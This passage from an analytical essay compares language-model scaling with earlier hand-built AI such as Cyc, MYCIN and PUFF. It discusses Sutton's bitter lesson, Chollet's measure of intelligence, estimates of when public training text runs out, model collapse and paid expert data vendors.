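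Models can also use the proof checker Lean. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a model might write in Lean's language that the numbers are 2m and 2n, and that their sum is twice m + n. Lean checks that 2m + 2n equals 2(m + n) and accepts the proof. If the model had written m × n instead of m + n, Lean would have reported an error, and the model could have tried again. The model guesses at proofs, and Lean guarantees that any proof it accepts is correct. AAAI likewise distinguishes the merely plausible reasoning of language models from formal reasoning, which comes with guarantees. In its survey, 61.8% of those who answered thought that human-level reasoning would require at least half of a system's techniques to be symbolic.

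Proponents reply that the model learns to use these tools from examples and from reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that use a tool well. No programmer writes a rule telling it when to open the interpreter or which step of a proof to try. The symbolic part also contains much less knowledge than Cyc did. Cyc's assertions encoded facts about daughters, first steps and smiles, whereas an interpreter contains no facts about the problem it is used to solve. Lean is a less clear case, because it comes with a large library of mathematics that people wrote by hand.

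Language models can find proofs at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad without an automated proof checker. In 2024 Google DeepMind reached the silver-medal standard with systems that relied on formal languages, including Lean, in which a computer can check proofs. A year later both Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard with language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary prose. A checker is still valuable for long proofs that people would struggle to verify.

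Marcus is right that a model with an interpreter is more than a scaled-up text predictor, and this also counts against the narrow reading. The middle reading holds, because learning to use a calculator is still learning. It would be in doubt if developers found they had to write the strategy by hand as well.

### Revisions and excuses

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed a way to tell a fair revision from an excuse. He argued in 1970 that scientists rarely give up a central idea when a prediction fails. They change one of the assumptions around it instead, and he called the resulting series of theories a research programme. A programme is progressive if the changes predict new facts and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if the changes only explain failures after the fact.

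Astronomy has an example of each outcome. When Uranus strayed from the path Newton's theory predicted, Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. He calculated where the planet should be, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune very close to that spot. He later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it.

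Cyc's central idea was that enough hand-written knowledge would let a program learn for itself. Lenat boldly predicted a new fact, that this learning would start in the mid-1990s, and he was wrong. Later changes were mostly repairs. The specialised reasoners made the program faster but gave no reason to expect learning to begin by any particular date. By Lakatos's standard Cyc was degenerating, although its builders started with a more testable plan than many scientists do.

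Predictions about scaling language models have a better record. When Hoffmann's team revised the advice on model size, they predicted that a smaller model would beat Gopher, and it did. OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy on competition mathematics rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and more time to think. This implied that a successor given more of both would be stronger, and o3 was. The excuse for the flat years was that companies had not really been scaling pretraining, which implied that loss would fall once they resumed. Loss did then fall, but this is a weaker success than the others because there are no figures for computation.

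The record also has gaps. Branwen asked in 2020 whether anyone had predicted, quantitatively, that GPT-3's new abilities would appear where they did, and answered "Not that I know of." And if Sutskever is right that developers model their training tasks on the tests, they built in some of the rise in scores rather than predicting it. That objection can't explain the groundbreaking results in mathematics that overfeed.news reports from OpenAI, because a training set can't contain the solution to an unsolved problem.

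Lakatos did not think people could use his criterion to decide when to abandon a programme, because a degenerating programme may recover. Neural networks did so after they looked finished in the 1970s and again in the 1990s. Paul Feyerabend objected that a standard with no time limit hardly restrains anyone. In 1995, for example, an observer could not have used it to condemn Cyc, because Lenat's forecast was still open.

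Forecasts about language models are open in the same way. Pachocki has named the range of loss at which he expects further transformative abilities, but "transformative" could describe many results. Sutskever expects a system that learns as well as a person to arrive in 5 to 20 years, and doubts that the current approach will produce it. He would be wrong about that approach if a model trained by today's methods learned an unfamiliar skill from about ten hours of practice, which is his estimate of what a teenager needs to learn to drive.

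## Learned knowledge and hand-built knowledge

Proponents of scaling often cite learning as the clearest difference from earlier failures. People wrote MYCIN's rules and Cyc's assertions by hand, while a language model gets its knowledge from training. This contrast combines three things that can vary separately: who puts the knowledge in, what form it takes inside the system, and who can inspect it.

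### Who, what form, and who can look

A Cyc axiom such as "people love their children" is clearly hand-built, while what a model picks up from a web page in its pretraining text is learned. Other cases mix the two. Workers label photographs with words such as "cat" so that a network can learn to recognise cats. For the reinforcement learning stage, specialists write grading rubrics, which are lists of criteria that another model uses to score each attempt. For a question about chest pain, a doctor's rubric might give three points to an answer that tells the patient to call an ambulance, and take off two for a wrong dose.

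| | Who puts it in | What form it takes | Who can inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc axiom | An employee, on purpose | A sentence of logic, stored as written | Anyone with access to the knowledge base |
| Hand-labelled image | A worker chooses the label, and training finds the features that go with it | A readable label, then changes to the weights | Anyone with the dataset can check the label, but not simply read the weights |
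| Web page used in pretraining | Its author, usually for human readers | Ordinary text, then changes to the weights | Anyone can read a public page, but often only the developer knows if it was used |
| Grading rubric | A specialist, on purpose | Readable criteria, then changes to the weights | Usually only the developer |

The rubric is close to a MYCIN rule, because a specialist again writes down what matters in a case. But the doctor only has to say how to recognise a good answer, and the model has to learn how to produce one during training.

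A trained person could follow Cyc's axioms, but the company never released the full collection. Publishing a language model's weights also reveals little about the text used to train it. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked 41 model releases against 24 requirements for disclosure about pretraining. The 27 "open-weight" releases, whose developers published the weights but little else, met about five requirements on average. Developers gave the amount of training data for 23 of these, but did not give an adequate breakdown by subject for any. The other 14 releases, whose developers also shared code and data or enough information to reproduce them, met about 16. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, sampled 40 technical reports and found only one that gave all three of the data mixture, the number of tokens and the amount of computation.

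Even complete access to the training text would not show what a model retained from it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a significant gap between a larger and a smaller model on tests of factual knowledge, which the developers had expected because more parameters help a model retain more from pretraining. The facts are in some sense in the weights, but finding where takes research, whereas a Cyc employee could search for the line that stated a fact.

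### Counting assertions and tokens

Dividing Cyc's 30 million assertions by its 2,000 person-years gives 15,000 a year per person, and dividing its $200 million cost by the same 30 million gives about $7 each. With 250 eight-hour days in a year, each person produced one assertion every eight minutes. That isn't slow for work that includes writing, testing and checking. The builders' bigger mistake was about how much knowledge they would need. Lecture slides from the University of Mannheim, *Public Knowledge Graphs* (2025), give an early estimate of 350 person-years and 250,000 rules. Cyc eventually took almost six times the labour, and its staff wrote 120 times as many entries without reaching the goal. (Many entries are simple facts rather than rules, so the second ratio is somewhat unfair.)

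*Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI pretrained a model on 15.5 trillion tokens. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the company then trained it on another 15 trillion tokens, including non-text data, to make Kimi K2.5. The combined total is about a million tokens for every assertion in Cyc. Entering that many tokens by hand, at the rate Cyc's staff entered assertions, would take two billion person-years.

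But tokens and assertions are different units. A token may be a comma or half a word. If each of Cyc's assertions takes 20 tokens to state in English, Cyc comes to 600 million tokens, or about a fifty-thousandth of Kimi K2.5's training data. This comparison is unfair to Cyc because its staff tried to enter each thing once and checked it, while the web repeats the capital of France many times and contains many falsehoods. An assertion can also be very general. "People love their children" applies to every parent, and a program can combine it with other assertions to reach conclusions that nobody entered. However, a paragraph of prose also contains grammar, tone and hints about what its author took for granted, which Cyc's staff would have had to encode separately.

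Labour is perhaps a better common measure. If people write 1,000 tokens an hour for 2,000 hours a year, the original 15.5 trillion tokens represent nearly eight million person-years, about 4,000 times the labour in Cyc. Copies and machine-written text inflate this estimate, possibly by a lot. Even so, a language model probably draws on far more human work than Cyc did, though Moonshot did not have to employ the people who did most of that work.

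### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made the best-known case against building knowledge in by hand in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a two-page essay. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Computation gets exponentially cheaper, so researchers have massively more of it within slightly longer than a typical project lasts.
2. Researchers plan as though the amount were fixed. The natural way to improve a system is then to build in what they know about the problem.
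3. This helps at first, but the gains level off. It also takes time away from general methods, and it complicates systems in ways that make extra computation harder to use.
4. Search and learning keep improving as computation grows, so systems based on them eventually win.

His evidence is a series of cases. Deep search beat chess programs that relied on human understanding of the game, and the same happened in Go 20 years later, when search was combined with learning from self-play. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks with very little built-in knowledge replaced methods that looked for edges and other features chosen by researchers.

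Suppose a piece of hand-built knowledge helps a system as much as ten times the computation would, and the price of computation halves every two years. A rival without that knowledge can afford ten times as much computation in less than seven years. But the team with the knowledge can buy more computation too, and it would stay ahead if the knowledge kept giving the same tenfold advantage. Sutton's argument therefore depends on the claim that hand-built knowledge makes it harder to use more computation later. He admits that building in knowledge and using more computation need not conflict, and says only that they tend to in practice.

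Türkoğlu describes an experiment that gives his view some indirect support. Narang and colleagues tested many proposed improvements to the transformer, the network design behind language models, in one shared program. Most didn't improve performance. These were changes to a learning method and not facts about a subject, but the result suggests that researchers overrate their own additions.

Even if Sutton is right about which methods work best, it doesn't follow that the best one will reach general intelligence. Search was the best method for chess, but it brought general intelligence no closer. Sutton has since called the lesson "an empirical observation about a particular period in history", so it need not hold for the next 70 years.

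### Sutton's doubt about language models

Sutton isn't sure that language models follow the bitter lesson, though people often cite his essay as a reason to scale them up. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, published in September 2025, he said that they clearly use massive computation, but that they're "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge." He expects them to lose to systems that learn from experience, by trying things and seeing what works. Language models would then repeat the mistake the essay describes, in which adding human knowledge makes a system better and feels good, until people find something that scales further.

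Later in the same interview, Sutton said that search and learning had "totally won" against methods based on human knowledge, and he found the success of language models gratifying. The two remarks are consistent if we distinguish how a system gets its knowledge from where that knowledge comes from. Language models learn their knowledge instead of having it written in by hand, and learning is the approach that won. But they learn mostly from what people wrote, and Sutton thinks learning from experience will outperform that.

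Patel suggested that a language model could be the starting point for learning from experience. Reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward. If a pretrained model solves one problem in 100, 1,000 attempts give it about ten successes to learn from, while a network with random weights would almost certainly get none. Sutton replied that researchers could always have started with human knowledge and moved to scalable methods later, but in practice this had always turned out badly. He speculated that people get locked into the approach they began with.

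AlphaGo shows that "always" is too strong. DeepMind trained it to imitate human Go players before having it play against itself, and it beat one of the world's best players in 2016. Within two years DeepMind had built AlphaZero, which was stronger and used no human games. AlphaZero's success supports Sutton's preference for learning from experience, but starting with human games did not trap the researchers. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), Patel accepted several of Sutton's criticisms but still argued that imitation is continuous with reinforcement learning and complements it.

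They also disagreed about what recent successes in mathematics show. Patel pointed out that models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and asked why the same training couldn't work elsewhere. Sutton thinks mathematics is different because a system can calculate the consequences of its assumptions, whereas it has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world by observing them. If he is right, further mathematical results wouldn't settle their disagreement.

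### Whether scaling deepened the dependence on people

Anna Rogers, who studies language processing, goes further in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, an essay for the 2026 ICLR conference's blog. She points out that Sutton's essay is about the knowledge of researchers who build systems, which leaves a loophole for knowledge that other people put into the training data. She thinks scaling has worsened the dependence on handcrafted knowledge and given researchers less control over it.

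She blames the analogy with games. A program can generate as many games of Go as its makers want, covering whatever positions they want to study, and the rules determine who won. But people have to write text, and its quality depends on why they wrote it. In her view, model-generated text doesn't solve the problem, because the model also got its knowledge from people.

One of Rogers's examples is FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. OpenAI had privileged access to the test's data when it announced its results, and Rogers takes this as a sign that even such a talented company regards task-specific human knowledge as the best strategy. This is weak evidence, because wanting access to the problems doesn't show that access to them produced the score. She adds that Google's Gemini 3 reportedly did better without such access.

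Her stronger evidence is that developers choose training text by training models on different selections and keeping the ones that lead to the best scores on tests chosen beforehand. She compares this to the old practice of writing hundreds of patterns by hand, except that developers now collect hundreds of examples of each pattern. She also cites Ilya Sutskever's view that reinforcement learning after pretraining takes more knowledge engineering than pretraining does. Grading rubrics are a good example of this knowledge engineering.

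Whether she is right depends on what "dependence" means:

- The amount of human writing that models use has certainly grown. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, and Moonshot used about 50 times as many for Kimi K2.
- The work that people do specially for the system is a different matter. Every hour spent on Cyc was work of this kind, while most authors of web pages had no thought of training a model. Paid specialists now do more of it, but pretraining itself made a great deal of it unnecessary.
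- Dependence could also mean that models can't go beyond what people already know. That is doubtful where a program can check the answers. If a model writes 100 attempts at a proof and a checker accepts three, those three are new training data that no person wrote, and they may contain something that no person knew.

The last point limits her claim about generated text, though perhaps less than it seems. Rogers says the dependence is unavoidable when human knowledge is a big part of what a system models, and she contrasts this with physics and abstract logic. No checker can determine what a contract usually means in a particular trade, or whether a joke will offend.

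She also thinks language has a long tail of rare cases that systems will remain unable to handle. Suppose there are a million patterns, and the r-th most common is used in proportion to 1/r, as is roughly true of words. The 1,000 most common patterns then account for 52% of all use, the top 10,000 for 68% and the top 100,000 for 84%, so each further 16 points of coverage takes ten times as many patterns. This is as serious a problem for a team collecting examples as for a team writing rules, but only if a system can handle only the patterns it was given. A model that learns something general from the common patterns may handle many of the rare ones.

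### Explicit and tacit knowledge

Some knowledge is hard to build in because people can't put it into words. The polymath Michael Polanyi called it tacit knowledge and summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". Most people recognise a friend's face immediately but couldn't write instructions that would let a stranger recognise it. People can state explicit knowledge, such as the rules of chess or a company's refund policy.

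Subbarao Kambhampati uses this distinction in *Polanyi's Revenge and AI's New Romance with Tacit Knowledge* (Communications of the ACM, 2021) to explain the order in which AI succeeded at different tasks. Programs reasoned like specialists decades before they could recognise a cat, because specialists could state some of their rules but nobody could state how to see. Computers became good at perception only when labelled data became plentiful.

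Hubert Dreyfus went further, according to Lowney's *The Rise of the Machine* (2026), and held that computers would never drive cars because nobody could spell out the skill in the explicit instructions they require. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities. Dreyfus may well have been right that no one could write the skill down, but engineers didn't have to, because computers could learn much of it from examples.

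Kambhampati complains that researchers then went too far and insisted that machines learn things people could simply have told them. One group had a system learn to solve Rubik's Cube from billions of examples, although the rules are simple. He had also heard of companies turning their written procedures into data so that a system could learn the procedures from it. He compares this to an employee who refuses to read the company's procedures and tries to work them out by watching colleagues. Learning such things from data is wasteful and makes mistakes harder to find. For example, surgical ink on the skin next to harmless moles easily misled a commercially approved system for detecting melanoma. A doctor could have told the system to ignore the ink if it had been able to accept such instructions.

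Language models have weakened this objection since 2021. A user can paste a refund policy into the prompt and ask the model to follow it, so a learned system can now take explicit advice in plain English. But unlike MYCIN, which had to follow its rules, the model may apply the policy correctly 99 times and then fail to follow it the next time.

Much of what Cyc's staff encoded was knowledge that people rarely state but can state if asked, such as that parents love their children. Cyc could store this knowledge at $7 an entry. It had no good way to store knowledge that people can't state. Learning from examples provides one, as long as the data contains enough traces of the skill.

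### Buying skill with rules or with data

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that good performance alone doesn't show that a system is intelligent, whether its knowledge is learned or hand-built. He reasoned that developers can give a system as much skill at a task as they like by adding either built-in knowledge (which he calls priors) or training data.

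The more familiar way to give a program skill is through priors, the knowledge its designers build in. An engineer who writes a chatbot as a long list of if-then answers has put their own intelligence into the design, and nobody expects the chatbot to handle a question that isn't on the list. To show that data can also provide skill, Chollet imagines a program that stores situations together with the right action for each. Given a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and copies the action. This is learning of a sort, and with enough examples the program can master any video game, but it never gets better at handling situations unlike its examples.

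Learning can require an enormous amount of data. If two numbers describe a situation and each has ten possible values, 100 examples cover every case. With 20 numbers, covering every case takes 10²⁰ examples. Chollet mentions a finding that 30 million training situations weren't enough for a network to learn to drive.

He lists Deep Blue among systems made entirely of built-in knowledge, while Sutton counts it as a victory over built-in knowledge. Both descriptions are fair, because engineers wrote Deep Blue's instructions and it learned very little, but it won by searching so many positions. We therefore can't conclude that a system's strength came from what people put in just because it was hand-built.

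Chollet proposed to measure intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, for a given level of skill, his measure is

intelligence = average over tasks of [difficulty of generalising / (priors + experience)]

If two systems reach the same skill on the same task, but one needed ten times as much total prior knowledge and experience, that one scores a tenth as high. By this standard, trillions of training tokens greatly lower a language model's score, as 30 million assertions would lower Cyc's.

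Critics can accept Chollet's warning about tests without defining intelligence as efficient learning. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, replies that efficient learning is surely one sign of intelligence, but that the everyday notion probably doesn't reduce to it. General intelligence, in the sense of being able to do or learn most mental work, doesn't require efficiency either. A model trained once on a vast amount of text would have it if the model could then do nearly any job.

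Chollet's argument is stronger for tasks that nobody prepared the system for, because developers can't use training data or hand-written rules to produce skill at a task they haven't anticipated. He designed a test called ARC to measure skill at such tasks. He also allowed that a learning machine may be intelligent, and that methods based on neural networks might generalise more strongly than they did in 2019. So the fact that a model learned its skills doesn't establish general intelligence or count against it. Evidence has to come from tasks very different from the training data.

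### Which causes of Cyc's failure remain

With learning, people no longer have to write and check each assertion by hand. Learning also helps with the slowness that led Cyc's staff to switch off its general reasoner. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them, about 3%, for any one token, because part of the network selects which other parts to run. Developers can therefore build models that hold more knowledge without slowing their answers in proportion.

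Language models still need knowledge that people have produced wherever no program or experiment can check the models' own attempts. Mistakes are also harder to correct than they were in Cyc. A Cyc employee could delete a false assertion, but a developer usually has to train a language model further, and Sutton notes that training a network on something new often damages what it learned before.

Pretraining may also leave unsolved the problem that mattered most to Lenat, who wanted a system that would keep learning by itself. Sutton describes the dream behind language models as teaching the system everything beforehand so that it never has to learn during its life, and he thinks the world is too big for that. A new employee becomes useful by learning what particular clients want and how one company works, and no training corpus contains those details. A model can use them while they are in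 the text it is working on, but its weights don't change. Developers can collect records of such work and train the next version on them, but people then have to decide what to collect, and each company would need its own version.

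## Running out of training data and the knowledge acquisition bottleneck

An expert system could grow only as fast as its builders could interview specialists and turn their knowledge into rules. Researchers call this limit the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, a name they usually credit to Edward Feigenbaum. Pretraining avoids the interviews by using text people have already written. Some sceptics argue that the bottleneck has only moved, because developers are using up the text much faster than people write it.

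### Interviews, conflicting rules and upkeep

Feigenbaum's group at Stanford ran into the problem with Dendral, its program for working out molecular structures. According to *Knowledge Engineering*, a later chapter by members of the group, programmers had written the atomic weight of carbon into the code and had to change the code whenever they met a new element or isotope. Keeping knowledge in separate rules made it easier to add, but somebody still had to find out the rules.

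Feigenbaum (1977) explained in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* that acquiring knowledge from experts was hard because an expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing". This tacit knowledge comes out only through painstaking work on many particular cases.

His main example was PUFF, a program that diagnosed lung disease from a breathing test. Its builders took MYCIN, removed the rules about infections and added 55 rules from one lung specialist. They used 100 patients' cases to find the rules, and tested each addition on further cases. The specialist was sometimes surprised or frustrated by gaps, inconsistencies and wrong diagnoses that followed logically from the existing rules. On 150 new cases, PUFF agreed with the specialist about 90 to 100% of the time.

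All this took less than 50 hours of the specialist's time, which Feigenbaum thought surprisingly little. It was little for one narrow task, but at that rate a million rules would take about 900,000 hours, or 450 working years, not counting the engineers' time.

One of PUFF's diagnoses also shows how rules can conflict. Two measurements suggested that a patient's airways were moderately severely obstructed, each with a certainty of 0.7, and another suggested severe obstruction with a certainty of 0.9. MYCIN's method combines two certainties a and b for the same conclusion as a + b(1 − a), which gave moderately severe obstruction a certainty of 0.91. PUFF reported that diagnosis because 0.91 slightly exceeded 0.9. If someone later added a sensible rule that gave "severe" a further certainty of 0.2, its total would rise to 0.92 and the diagnosis would change, although nobody had changed the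 old rules. Somebody has to find the pairs of rules that interact, and although most never do, there are 1,485 pairs among 55 rules and almost 125,000 among 500.

Rules also go out of date. XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation used to work out the parts for each computer order, had about 6,200 rules by 1987, and roughly half of them changed every year. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) reviewed several real projects and offered guidelines for choosing suitable applications. Choosing applications carefully could keep the labour manageable, but a general system has to handle whatever task comes up.

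### How much text there is

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) compares the supply of public human-written text with the amount that language models use. It estimates that Google's index covers 250 billion web pages, averaging 7,000 bytes of plain text each. At four bytes per token, that is about 440 trillion tokens. The paper's simulation, which allows for the uncertainty in each figure, gives 510 trillion, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

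Villalobos and colleagues adjusted this total for quality and repeated use. They judged that only 10 to 40% of deduplicated web text is good enough to train on, and they counted that text several times because a model can usefully train on it more than once. In their 2024 summary, they estimate the adjusted stock at 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

When Villalobos and colleagues estimated the stock of text available for training at 300 trillion tokens, the largest training sets had about 10 trillion and had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate, training sets would reach 300 trillion tokens in about four years. The researchers expected the stock to grow by at most 10% a year. They combined these trends with a projection of how much computation developers would have, and got a median date of 2028 for using up the stock, with an 80%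 range from 2026 to 2032. The date would be earlier if developers trained smaller models on extra text to make them cheaper to run.

The wide range of estimates for the stock has a limited effect on when it would run out, because demand was growing so fast. A stock ten times larger would last only another 2.6 years. Adding social media posts and private messages would gain about a year and a half, but would bring serious privacy and legal problems.

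Better methods have already moved the forecast by more than that. The 2022 version of the paper predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could be as useful as books and scientific papers, and that training on the same text several times did little harm. Kimi K2.5's roughly 30 trillion training tokens are only a tenth of the estimated stock, though the most secretive developers may have used more.

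Papers from 2026 still cite the 2024 estimate. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) gives a more alarming figure, that the available text covers only about 10% of what the next generation of models needs. This figure comes from assuming that developers already use nearly all the available text and will next want ten times as much, not from a new count of the text.

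There are other signs of scarcity. AI companies are buying used books in orders of up to a million copies, according to a July 2026 Chinese news report, 钛媒体's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*. A million books of 100,000 words each come to about 125 billion tokens, less than 1% of what Kimi K2 trained on, so the buyers presumably want quality more than quantity. Some languages have much less text than English. Chinese accounts for only 1.3% of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), and the Chinese government plans to build national datasets for AI. If the 1.3% share applied to the 510 trillion tokens, about 7 trillion would be in Chinese.

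### What the scaling law implies

If a developer keeps the text fixed and makes the model ever larger, the size penalty in Hoffmann's formula shrinks to zero and the loss approaches

L = E + B/D^β

which no model trained on D tokens can beat, however large it is. With the corrected coefficients and Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, the numbers are:

| Parameters | Computation, compared with Chinchilla | Loss |
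|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion | 10 times | 1.93 |
| 7 trillion | 100 times | 1.91 |
| No limit | No limit | 1.89 |

A model with ten times the parameters, trained on ten times the text, would use a hundred times the compute and perform slightly better than an infinitely large model trained on the old text.

With 300 trillion tokens the floor is 1.83, about 0.01 above the loss that the formula treats as unavoidable. So by the time public text runs out, pretraining may have achieved most of the reduction in loss that the formula allows. This estimate is a long extrapolation from small models, and a tiny fall in average loss can include a large gain in some skill. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that enlarging models after the text runs out would bring at most the same gain as another 100-fold increase in computation, and that progress would then plateau. OpenAI's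 steep fall in loss in 2026 suggests that pretraining had not yet reached a plateau.

### Training on the same text again

The simplest response to a shortage of training data is to train on the same text more than once. For *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained over 400 models, some on as many as 1,500 passes through the same text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters, trained on four passes through 44 billion tokens, had a loss only 0.5% higher than an identical model trained once on 178 billion unique tokens.

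They fitted a formula for the amount of new text that repeated text is worth:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant, estimated at about 15. Four passes are then worth 3.7 times as much as one, 16 passes are worth 10.5 times as much, and even endless repetition is worth no more than 16 times as much.

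Later work gives a lower estimate of the value of repeated text. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) found that a second pass is worth 87 to 102% as much as new text. But the average value of repeated tokens falls to half that of new ones after four or five passes at 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300. At 20 tokens per parameter, five passes are therefore worth about three times as much as one pass, far below 16 times. They also found that, with a fixed supply of text, more passes or a larger model eventually make the loss worse. The 2028 forecast already allows for repetition, so repeating text can't postpone that date again.

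*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) examined how low the loss could go with unlimited computation but only 200 million tokens of training text. With standard methods the best loss was 3.75. Larger models and extra passes through the text eventually made it worse, because the models fitted the training text too closely. The researchers countered this by raising weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero, to as much as 30 times the usual level. Larger models then kept improving, towards an estimated floor of 3.43. Training many models separately and averaging their predictions lowered the estimated floor to 3.17. The standard method would need about 5.2 times as much text to reach that loss.

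These floors are extrapolations to infinitely large models. The best system Kim and colleagues trained, a group of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, did as well as the standard method would with 3.75 times the text. Running several models for every answer takes more computation, but one small model trained to imitate a group of eight kept 83% of the benefit.

So the floor in a scaling law depends on the training method as well as the text. The gains may not hold at full size, since 200 million tokens is about 1/75,000 of what Moonshot used for Kimi K2, though the trend was steady up to 1.6 billion tokens. If demand for text kept growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, a single 5.2-fold saving would last less than two years. Developers would have to keep finding such savings or find a growing supply of text.

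### Text written by models

Models can produce plenty of text. OpenAI's alone were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day in 2024. But Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in 2023 that if each model is trained on the output of the one before, quality steadily declines, an effect they called model collapse. The output becomes more uniform and less like what people write.

When each model learns from the previous model's output, rare material disappears first. Suppose a phrase appears once in a sample of 10,000, and each new model exactly reproduces the frequencies in the sample it learned from. The next sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of leaving the phrase out. If it does, no later model can learn the phrase. After five generations, the chance that it has disappeared is 73%. Unusual words, mentions of uncommon diseases and minority opinions can disappear in the same way.

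Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that model collapse comes from throwing away the earlier data. Developers can instead keep the human text and add the generated text to it. In a simplified mathematical model, if each generation's output replaces the earlier data, the error after n generations is n times its original size. If the data accumulates, the error is multiplied by 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n², which never exceeds 1.65.

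Shumailov's team had also found that keeping a tenth of the original text limited the damage, so the two groups disagree more about what developers are likely to do than about the mathematics. No serious developer would delete its human text. But the web is filling up with generated pages, and someone collecting text in 2026 can't easily separate them from pages written by people.

Kim and colleagues point out that Gerstgrasser's comparisons did not hold the amount of data or computation equal. In their own experiment, they had a 300-million-parameter model generate text, then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original human text. The new model did better than the first model, with a loss of about 3.43 compared with 3.57.

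A student model trained on a teacher model's text can learn more than the teacher did, because the student also trained on the human text. Kim and colleagues suggest that this works like averaging two models. Generated text can help a model get more out of what people wrote, but it can't supply a fact about the world that was missing from that writing, such as the result of an experiment nobody has run.

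### Practice on tasks that a program can check

Some tasks need no human-written text because checking an answer is much easier than finding one. For example, a program can generate a random formula, such as x² sin x, and work out its derivative by fixed rules. A language model then has to find the original formula from the derivative. The program can produce millions of these problems for the reinforcement learning stage and check any answer by differentiating it. People had to write the differentiation rules once, but not the problems or solutions.

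The floor in the scaling law doesn't apply to this kind of practice either, because the formula describes how well a model predicts human text, while a model that practices is rewarded for correct answers. Villalobos and colleagues give the example of AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind trained purely on generated geometry problems. They wrote in their 2024 summary that synthetic data had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow domains such as mathematics and coding.

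*The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* argues that experimental science is harder for models than mathematics because checking a claim often requires a real experiment. A program can check a proof in seconds, but a laboratory may need months to test a new battery material. Published papers also leave out much of the process, such as how researchers investigated a failed measurement. Practice in mathematics may or may not make a model better at other work. Developers have gone back to relying on specialists for the many tasks that no program can grade.

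### Paying experts again

Mercor, an American company founded in 2023, recruits doctors, lawyers, writers and researchers to write and grade training material for AI developers. Its revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier and more than in all of 2025, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese report based on The Information's account of a financial document. About 91% of that revenue came from companies that build foundation models. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, or around $410 million in those six months, which is twice what Cyc cost over its whole history (without adjusting for inflation).

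Mercor is one of several such companies, along with Scale AI, Surge AI and Handshake AI. Investors valued Mercor at $10 billion in October 2025. In November 2026, Foody announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion.

In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues suggested a test based on spending. Leading developers were then spending far more on computation than on data, and the researchers expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck. It hasn't reversed. The data supplier Mercor reached an annual revenue rate of $2 billion in June 2026, but that is still small next to what its customers spend on computation.

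Some of the money now goes into training environments. One might be a working copy of an online shop where the model has to refund a customer and send an apology. A program then checks the shop's records to see whether the right customer got the right amount. In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, a company that makes these environments (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* notes that environments for computer use take a lot of routine software engineering. Once an environment exists, though, a model can practise in it thousands of times.

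Rogers counts this work as knowledge engineering, and the daily routine does look like PUFF's. Specialists work through cases, engineers run the system, and its mistakes show what the specialists left out. A model trained on the chest pain rubric may learn to recommend an ambulance for every ache, much as PUFF's incomplete rules led to wrong diagnoses. The tasks also need upkeep. When a model succeeds at one on every attempt, training has no better attempts to favour, so somebody has to write a harder task.

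But specialists now only have to recognise good work, which avoids the difficulty Feigenbaum thought most important. PUFF needed the steps from the measurements to the diagnosis, including steps its specialist couldn't put into words.

### Comparing the two shortages

One of PUFF's rules took nearly an hour of a specialist's time, and a Cyc assertion cost about $7. Existing web text costs almost nothing per token to collect, but paying people to write more would be expensive. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing eight hours a day could produce 70 trillion words in a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. That is less than a cent a word, but pretraining needs too many words for this to be practical.

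An expert-written task costs far more than a Cyc assertion did. If a specialist earning $100 an hour takes ten hours to write a task and its rubric, the task costs $1,000. Under those assumptions, Mercor's contractors could have produced about 410,000 tasks in the first half of 2026. To justify the $1,000, each task would have to improve a model much more than each assertion improved Cyc.

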